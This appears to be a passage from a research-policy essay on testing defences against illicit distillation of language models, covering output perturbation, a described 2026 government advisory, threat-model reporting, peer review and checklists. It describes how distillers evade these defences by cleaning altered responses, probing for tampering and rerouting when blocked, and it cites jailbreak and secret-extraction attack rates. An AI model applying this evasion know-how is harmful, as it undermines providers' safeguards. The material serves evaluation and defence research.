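In its February post, Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It makes no claim about how well they work. The post names the attackers and describes their accounts, volumes and prompts, but it doesn't say which attackers the safeguards should stop. A defence that disrupted training on reasoning traces might help against Moonshot's later campaign but do little about DeepSeek's grading requests.

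Libon and colleagues cite a report from the same month by Google's Threat Intelligence Group as a source on system-level measures, such as usage limits and monitoring. They also cite it and Anthropic's post as examples of providers describing distillation as intellectual property theft and a national security risk.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies buy access through resellers and shared subscriptions, and their systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The companies also check the quality of responses to detect defensive countermeasures.

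That last detail matters most for output perturbation. The minimal attacker that Libon and colleagues found in published evaluations trains on whatever the teacher returns, whereas the attacker in the advisory first inspects the responses for signs of tampering. Even if only some distillers inspect responses, a test against an attacker who ignores obvious damage provides little evidence of how well a defence works against those who do.

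The advisory also recommends that providers alter responses without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew could find a way around the changes. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested methods as shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and changes of style. SecureWorld's account doesn't include any measurement of how much these changes would harm a student. The evidence on changes of style is mixed, since Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that rewriting by a capable open model removed the protection.

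Press accounts differ on when providers should alter their answers. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* gives suspected malicious distillation as the condition. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes it as a measure for "high-confidence" malicious requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports two levels of response. Providers can vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit reasoning depth or switch them to a weaker model, and can secretly alter responses once they have confirmed the activity.

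The threshold affects how well the defence works. If a provider waits for confirmation, most of a distiller's data may already be clean, and style steering did little in that case. If the provider acts on suspicion, it catches more of the distiller's traffic but also gives worse answers to a larger number of honest customers. SecureWorld notes that a large business customer or someone running a benchmark can look much like a distiller. It also reports that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, so providers would have to identify these users correctly too.

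Secrecy is harder to rely on now that the agencies have published the recommendation. A distiller who reads the advisory knows that American providers may be altering responses, even without knowing which ones. A realistic threat model for these defences should therefore assume that the attacker expects them. The advisory has also reached readers far from AI research through WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities and summarised it in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

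A reporting standard for research papers wouldn't bind Anthropic or the US government, although Libon and colleagues want policy on these defences to specify the attacker too. Providers have a reason to keep the details of a live defence secret, but they could still disclose what kind of attacker they measured it against, because that doesn't reveal which accounts they have flagged or how they alter the text. Outsiders could better interpret Anthropic's October figure for the fall in harvested data if Anthropic also stated whether the distillers had changed their methods in response.

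## What stands in the way in publication and peer review?

Describing the attacker takes a paragraph, and the experimenters already know most of what belongs in it. Even so, the papers on ADS and DOGe left out how many prompts the attacker had and how many calls it made. A reporting standard takes effect only if conferences and journals adopt it and someone notices when a paper ignores it. Authors have reasons to avoid such a standard, and reviewers have limited means to enforce it.

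### Authors test their own defences

The researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attack that tests it. A strong attack may leave them without a publishable paper, while a weak one hurts their chances only if a reviewer objects. Even honest researchers who have spent months on a defence are likely to stop looking for attacks once the results look good. Almost all the researchers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had tried adaptive attacks but missed the ones that worked.

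Describing the attacker precisely also works against the author, because it makes the claim narrower and easier to refute. "Reduces the accuracy of students trained on unedited responses, at one call per prompt" sounds weaker than "prevents distillation", even if both rest on the same experiment. An author who states the limits voluntarily may therefore look worse than a competitor who doesn't. Requiring every submission to state them removes this disadvantage, which voluntary guidance can't do.

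Fear of criticism may add to the problem. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences and found that only 51% had released their source code. They suspect that some authors hold code back because they worry about being blamed for mistakes. If so, the same worry could discourage authors from making claims that others can easily test. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend what safety engineers call a just culture, in which people expect mistakes and learn from them.

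Outside researchers can correct a weak test later. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that adaptive attacks earlier broke more than 50 published defences. They doubt that this will happen again with language models, because the models cost more to run and the attacks take more manual work. Many researchers will lack the resources or the incentive to attempt them.

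ADS is a counterexample, since at least six other groups have tested it. But the paper was prominent, and anyone can run the test on small open models. Three of the six groups were also proposing rival defences, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in ADS and less reason to tune it well. A less prominent defence may never get an outside test, and then readers will have only its own paper's account of the attacker.

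Schwinn and colleagues regard universities as well placed to do this work because they don't share the commercial interests of model providers or safety start-ups. They are right about the commercial interests, but academics also compete for publications, and a new defence that seems to work is probably easier to publish than a careful account of one that doesn't.

### How often do security papers fall short?

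No one has published a count of how many papers on output perturbation defences omit a threat model. Three reviews of related research give some idea of how carefully authors describe their assumptions, but each measured something different.

Arp and colleagues, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), checked 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences for ten common faults. More than half of the papers had, at least in part, the fault they called an inappropriate threat model.

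The figure is weak evidence of how many distillation papers leave out the attacker. Arp and colleagues used the term for papers that ignored attacks on the machine learning itself, as when a malware author studies a detector to evade it, so a paper could describe its attacker clearly and still have this fault. The 30 papers also used machine learning for security tasks, such as detecting malware or finding vulnerable code, and Arp and colleagues picked them as representative examples rather than at random.

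Across all ten faults that Arp and colleagues looked for, the papers they reviewed discussed only 22% of the instances. They counted a fault as absent if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it, so in some cases a more modest sentence would have been enough to avoid the fault.

They also surveyed the researchers who wrote the papers, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the faults. The faults that respondents most often called easy to avoid concerned performance measures and the choice of parameters, at 62% each. Respondents thought an inappropriate threat model took more effort to avoid. That makes sense, because fixing it means designing and testing new attacks, but it doesn't imply that describing the attacker is hard.

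The 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed are closer to the subject, because all of them concerned the security of machine learning. They appeared at the same four conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 24 of them considered defences. Most described an attacker, but often in terms that conflicted with other papers. One paper's "grey-box" attacker knew almost everything about the model except its training data, which is how another paper defined a "white-box" attacker. A third stated in a single sentence both that the attacker had no access to the model and that the attacker had access to it through an API. Most papers described the model's output as "a probability", without explaining whether the attacker saw one score or all of them. The experiments on classifiers showed that whether a defence works can depend on this detail.

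The review also found that 27% of the papers never mentioned cost. In Libon and colleagues' terms, those papers could not have justified a query budget by what an attacker can afford.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the three reviews, covers all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine faults and found at least one in every paper. The most common was failing to identify the model precisely, for example by leaving out its version. This affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part, and none of those papers discussed it.

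Evertz and colleagues didn't count missing threat models either, but they found that most authors at leading conferences left out version numbers, which take even less effort to report than a description of an attacker. Evidently, leaving a useful and easily reported fact to the author's judgement isn't enough to ensure that it is reported.

### What testing costs

Libon and colleagues want defence papers to describe several attackers and report results for each. That work grows quickly. Their own tests of ADS covered five defence strengths, five query budgets and two interfaces, which meant training a separate student for each of the 50 combinations.

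Each row of the table gives the work needed for a complete test of a different size, assuming that the researchers collect responses for the largest query budget and reuse the first part of them for the smaller budgets.

| Attackers tested, at five strengths of ADS | Students to train | Teacher responses to collect |
|---|---|---|
| One call per problem, unedited text | 5 | 26,155 |
| The same, with and without cleaning the text | 10 | 26,155 |
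| Five query budgets, cleaned text | 25 | 104,620 |
| Five query budgets, with and without prefill | 50 | 209,240 |

Training each student three times to measure chance variation would raise the last row to 150 students, and also using three different student models would raise it to 450. Varying the interface adds even more, because each feature that can be on or off doubles the number of combinations. Six such features give 64 interfaces and 1,600 students before any repetition. This is why Libon and colleagues changed only prefill.

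It is hard to avoid repeating experiments, because results vary between runs. In the CALA experiments, results at the strongest setting had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points across runs. Reducing the uncertainty of the average to one point would take about 30 runs for that setting alone, because uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of runs. Most comparisons don't need such precision, but a ranking based on a gap of two or three points does.

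Researchers often save money by testing on less data. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found tests of attacks and defences for language models that used as few as 40 prompts. Even with 150 prompts, an attack that succeeds on half of them has a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. If each group picks its own subset, the next group also has to rerun every earlier method on its own data before it can compare them.

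Small technical choices add more variation. Beyer and colleagues ran one jailbreak attack on one model with several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% when the model had a system prompt and fell to 47% without one. A system prompt belongs in an interface profile, but some of the other differences, such as how the attack program filtered special characters, are too detailed for a short description of the attacker, so readers need the code to see them.

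These costs are a good reason not to demand the whole grid from every author, but they don't justify testing only one attacker. The second row of the table needs no new responses from the teacher, because the authors would delete the repeated passages from text they already have and train five more students. For ADS, deleting these passages raised the student's accuracy well above the published level at every strength tested. Local steps like this are the easiest to add, and any attacker can take them.

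### A model that changes after publication

Libon and colleagues want researchers to retest a defence whenever the interface changes. No one is responsible for doing this once a paper is published. The authors have usually moved on to other work, and conferences have no process for updating robustness claims in their proceedings.

The model can change too, even if its name stays the same. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study that had used GPT-4 to find hateful posts but had not specified the version. The three versions they tried caught 82%, 62% and 41% of the hateful posts. In another test, they used 16 kinds of attack to make models reveal a secret. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against another. The same uncertainty applies to a distillation study that uses a commercial model as the teacher, although these experiments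 did not involve distillation.

Most published tests of ADS avoid this difficulty by using open models, which anyone can download and keep. Even then, authors need to specify which copy they used, because people often compress open models by storing each parameter with fewer bits. For one distributor's copies of CodeLlama, Evertz and colleagues found that the same attacks succeeded 58% of the time on a 4-bit version and 19% on the uncompressed one.

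Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies offer researchers special APIs with model versions that stay fixed for a guaranteed period. This would make results easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't show how a defence performs on the interface that customers and attackers use.

Authors can largely solve the reporting problem by dating the claim. "Tested in June 2026 on an API without prefill" remains true after the provider changes the API, and readers can see that the claim may no longer apply. The provider is then the natural party to retest, since it knows about the change in advance and has the most to lose.

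### A loosely defined problem

An author might object that threat models suited image classifiers but don't suit language models. A 2025 position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, gives some support to this view. Older research clearly defined the attacker's aim, the limits on the attacker and the measure of success. In jailbreak research, the attacker may send any text and wants a "harmful" response, which people define differently. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. A defence could get a perfect score by using the same judge to block responses.

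Schwinn and colleagues make a similar complaint about vague definitions. For example, some robustness tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even though some models' developers never tried to prevent it.

Distillation is easier to define than jailbreaking. A student either solves a maths problem or doesn't, and both the provider and the attacker can count calls. The objection is stronger for customers, because usefulness is no easier to measure here than elsewhere, as the ADS response about tennis balls showed. It also applies to attackers who want something other than correct answers, such as a model's style or general conversational ability. An author can still say that the test covered only mathematics.

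Rando and colleagues propose that every paper state whether it studies a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding, and that readers judge it by that purpose. This would suit a method like ADS, which its developers could have presented as evidence that altered text can harm a student the defence has never seen. Their experiments support that claim well, and it doesn't depend on what a commercial API allows. An author who claims that ADS blocks attacks has to describe the attack, because whether ADS blocks it depends on what the API allows.

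Schwinn and colleagues recommend that researchers work on simpler problems they can measure reliably. They acknowledge the main objection, that progress on a simplified problem can create a false sense of security about the real one. Stating the simplification next to the result reduces that danger and takes little effort.

### What a reviewer can check

Peer review has a poor record of catching weak tests. ICLR 2018 reviewers accepted seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, and reviewers at three leading conferences accepted the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues later broke. Finding the flaw usually meant building an attack, which reviewers aren't expected to do.

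Even judging a paper from its text alone takes more work than most reviewers can give it. Arp and colleagues had six reviewers, all published in machine learning and security. Two of them read each paper independently, and a third joined the discussion and could settle disputes. They revised their criteria twice and each time re-examined the papers they had already reviewed. Evertz and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines and tested them on a few papers, but still needed ten-person meetings to settle the hardest cases. A conference reviewer has several papers to read in a few weeks, often without written criteria for this question, and may know a lot about training language models but little about security.

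Reviewers will disagree about whether an attacker is realistic, but anyone can check in a minute whether the paper gives the number of calls. A standard will be easier to enforce if it asks for facts that reviewers can check this easily.

The wording of the questions matters for the same reason. If a form asks whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access, an author can write "black-box", and a reviewer without security training will probably accept it. That answer leaves out whether the attacker sees logprobs or can use prefill. Like Athalye and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues advise researchers to drop these labels, and they want a description of each part of the system.

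Reviewers can also misjudge the effort behind an attack if they look only at its query count. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but its two members took 42 days. A single person finished in 12 days with 608 queries. In distillation a program makes the queries, so the query count is a better guide to effort, but it still leaves out the skill needed to work out how to clean the responses.

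Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no open-source implementation or don't belong to an established testing framework, so that results from different papers are comparable. Applied strictly, this would discourage adaptive attacks, which researchers have to design for each new defence. Results can be comparable without excluding adaptive attacks if each paper includes some standard attacks and at least one adaptive attack with its code.

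### Do reporting checklists work?

Conferences already use checklists. NeurIPS, which accepted the ADS paper for its main track in 2025, rejects submissions that arrive without one. The 2025 checklist had questions on topics including claims, limitations, experimental details and computing resources, but none specifically on the attacker in a security claim. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. Under the guidance on limitations, authors were supposed to point out strong assumptions, and assuming that the attacker never edits the text is arguably one. The published paper still doesn't give the number of calls or describe the interface. General questions about assumptions evidently don't prompt every author to think about the attacker.

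Medical and animal research have more experience with checklists, and the results are mixed. The strongest evidence comes from *A Randomised Controlled Trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE Guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019). ARRIVE is a set of guidelines on what a report of an animal experiment should contain. The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2015. For about half of them, chosen at random, the journal asked the authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know which group a manuscript was in.

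Trained assessors then checked the manuscripts against a version of the guidelines broken down into 108 items. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Compliance clearly improved for only one part of the guidelines, describing how the animals were kept, from 52.1% of manuscripts without the checklist to 74.1% with it.

Full compliance with 108 items is very demanding, and a form with six or seven questions should be easier to complete. But the trial shows that asking for a checklist changes little in the paper when a poor answer has no consequence. Hair and colleagues suggested stricter editorial policies or a focus on a few key items.

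CONSORT, a similar standard for reports of clinical trials, has a more encouraging record. *Does Use of the CONSORT Statement Impact the Completeness of Reporting of Randomised Controlled Trials Published in Medical Journals?* (Turner et al., 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't. Of 27 measures of reporting, 25 were better in the endorsing journals, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The comparison was observational, and journals that endorse a standard may also have more careful editors and attract more careful authors, so CONSORT may explain only part of the difference.

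Software could take over some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model compared papers with the authors' checklist answers. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a follow-up survey, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% intended to revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. The trial had no control group, and volunteers may be unusually willing to act on the tool's advice.

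Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could fool the assistant, and found that made-up justifications improved its ratings. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but a model that reads only the paper can't verify what the authors ran. It could still reliably flag a paper that omits the number of calls, which is the check that matters most for a reporting standard.

### Three forms of a requirement

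A conference could add a question to its existing checklist, require a short table in the paper, or make an adequate threat model a condition of acceptance. The table below compares these three options. Its entries are estimates from the evidence above, since no conference has compared the options for security papers.

| Form | Cost to authors | Work for reviewers | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
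| Checklist question | A few minutes | Very little, if they read the answer | High: "yes, see section 3" may point to a vague paragraph |
| Short mandatory table | An hour or less for facts the authors already have | A minute or two to see that it is complete | Moderate: blanks are obvious, but authors can still choose an easy attacker |
| Condition of acceptance | From an hour to hundreds of training runs, depending on what counts as adequate | High, because reviewers must judge the choice of attacker | Lower, but decisions will vary between reviewers |

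The checklist question is the easiest to introduce and probably the weakest. The answer is often in an appendix that few readers open, and the ARRIVE trial suggests that completing a form doesn't reliably improve the paper. The question might still help authors who hadn't thought about a threat model. For them, "How many times may the attacker query the model?" would work better than "Do you state a threat model?"

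Readers see a table in the main text. An author who has to fill in a row headed "Steps taken to clean the responses before training" must either describe a step or write "none". Writing "none" is honest and easy, but every reader and rival then knows what to try next. The table also separates facts that a single paragraph can blur, such as the number of prompts and the number of calls. Authors would need permission to write "not applicable", because some defences don't fit the same template, and a few authors would misuse that permission.

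Neither form prevents an author from choosing an attacker the defence is sure to beat. Making a realistic threat model a condition of acceptance could prevent this, but the reviews by Arp, Evertz and their colleagues suggest that judging realism consistently would take a lot of expert time. Strict reviewers might also demand attacks that only a well-funded laboratory can run. Most distillation studies so far have used models of a few billion parameters because academic groups can't afford larger ones, and a rule that excluded these studies would also have excluded much of the evidence against ADS.

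A venue could make the table compulsory without asking reviewers to judge the attacker. An organiser or a program would return any submission with missing rows, just as NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist. Reviewers could then spend their time checking whether the experiments support the claim for the attacker described.

Testing several attackers needs a different rule, because the work required depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a defence lowers the accuracy of students trained on unedited text, at one call per prompt, it needs no tests beyond the one already run. The claim that a defence blocks distillation is much broader, so reviewers can reasonably ask for tests with at least cleaned text and a larger query budget. Authors who can't run those tests could still make the narrower claim.
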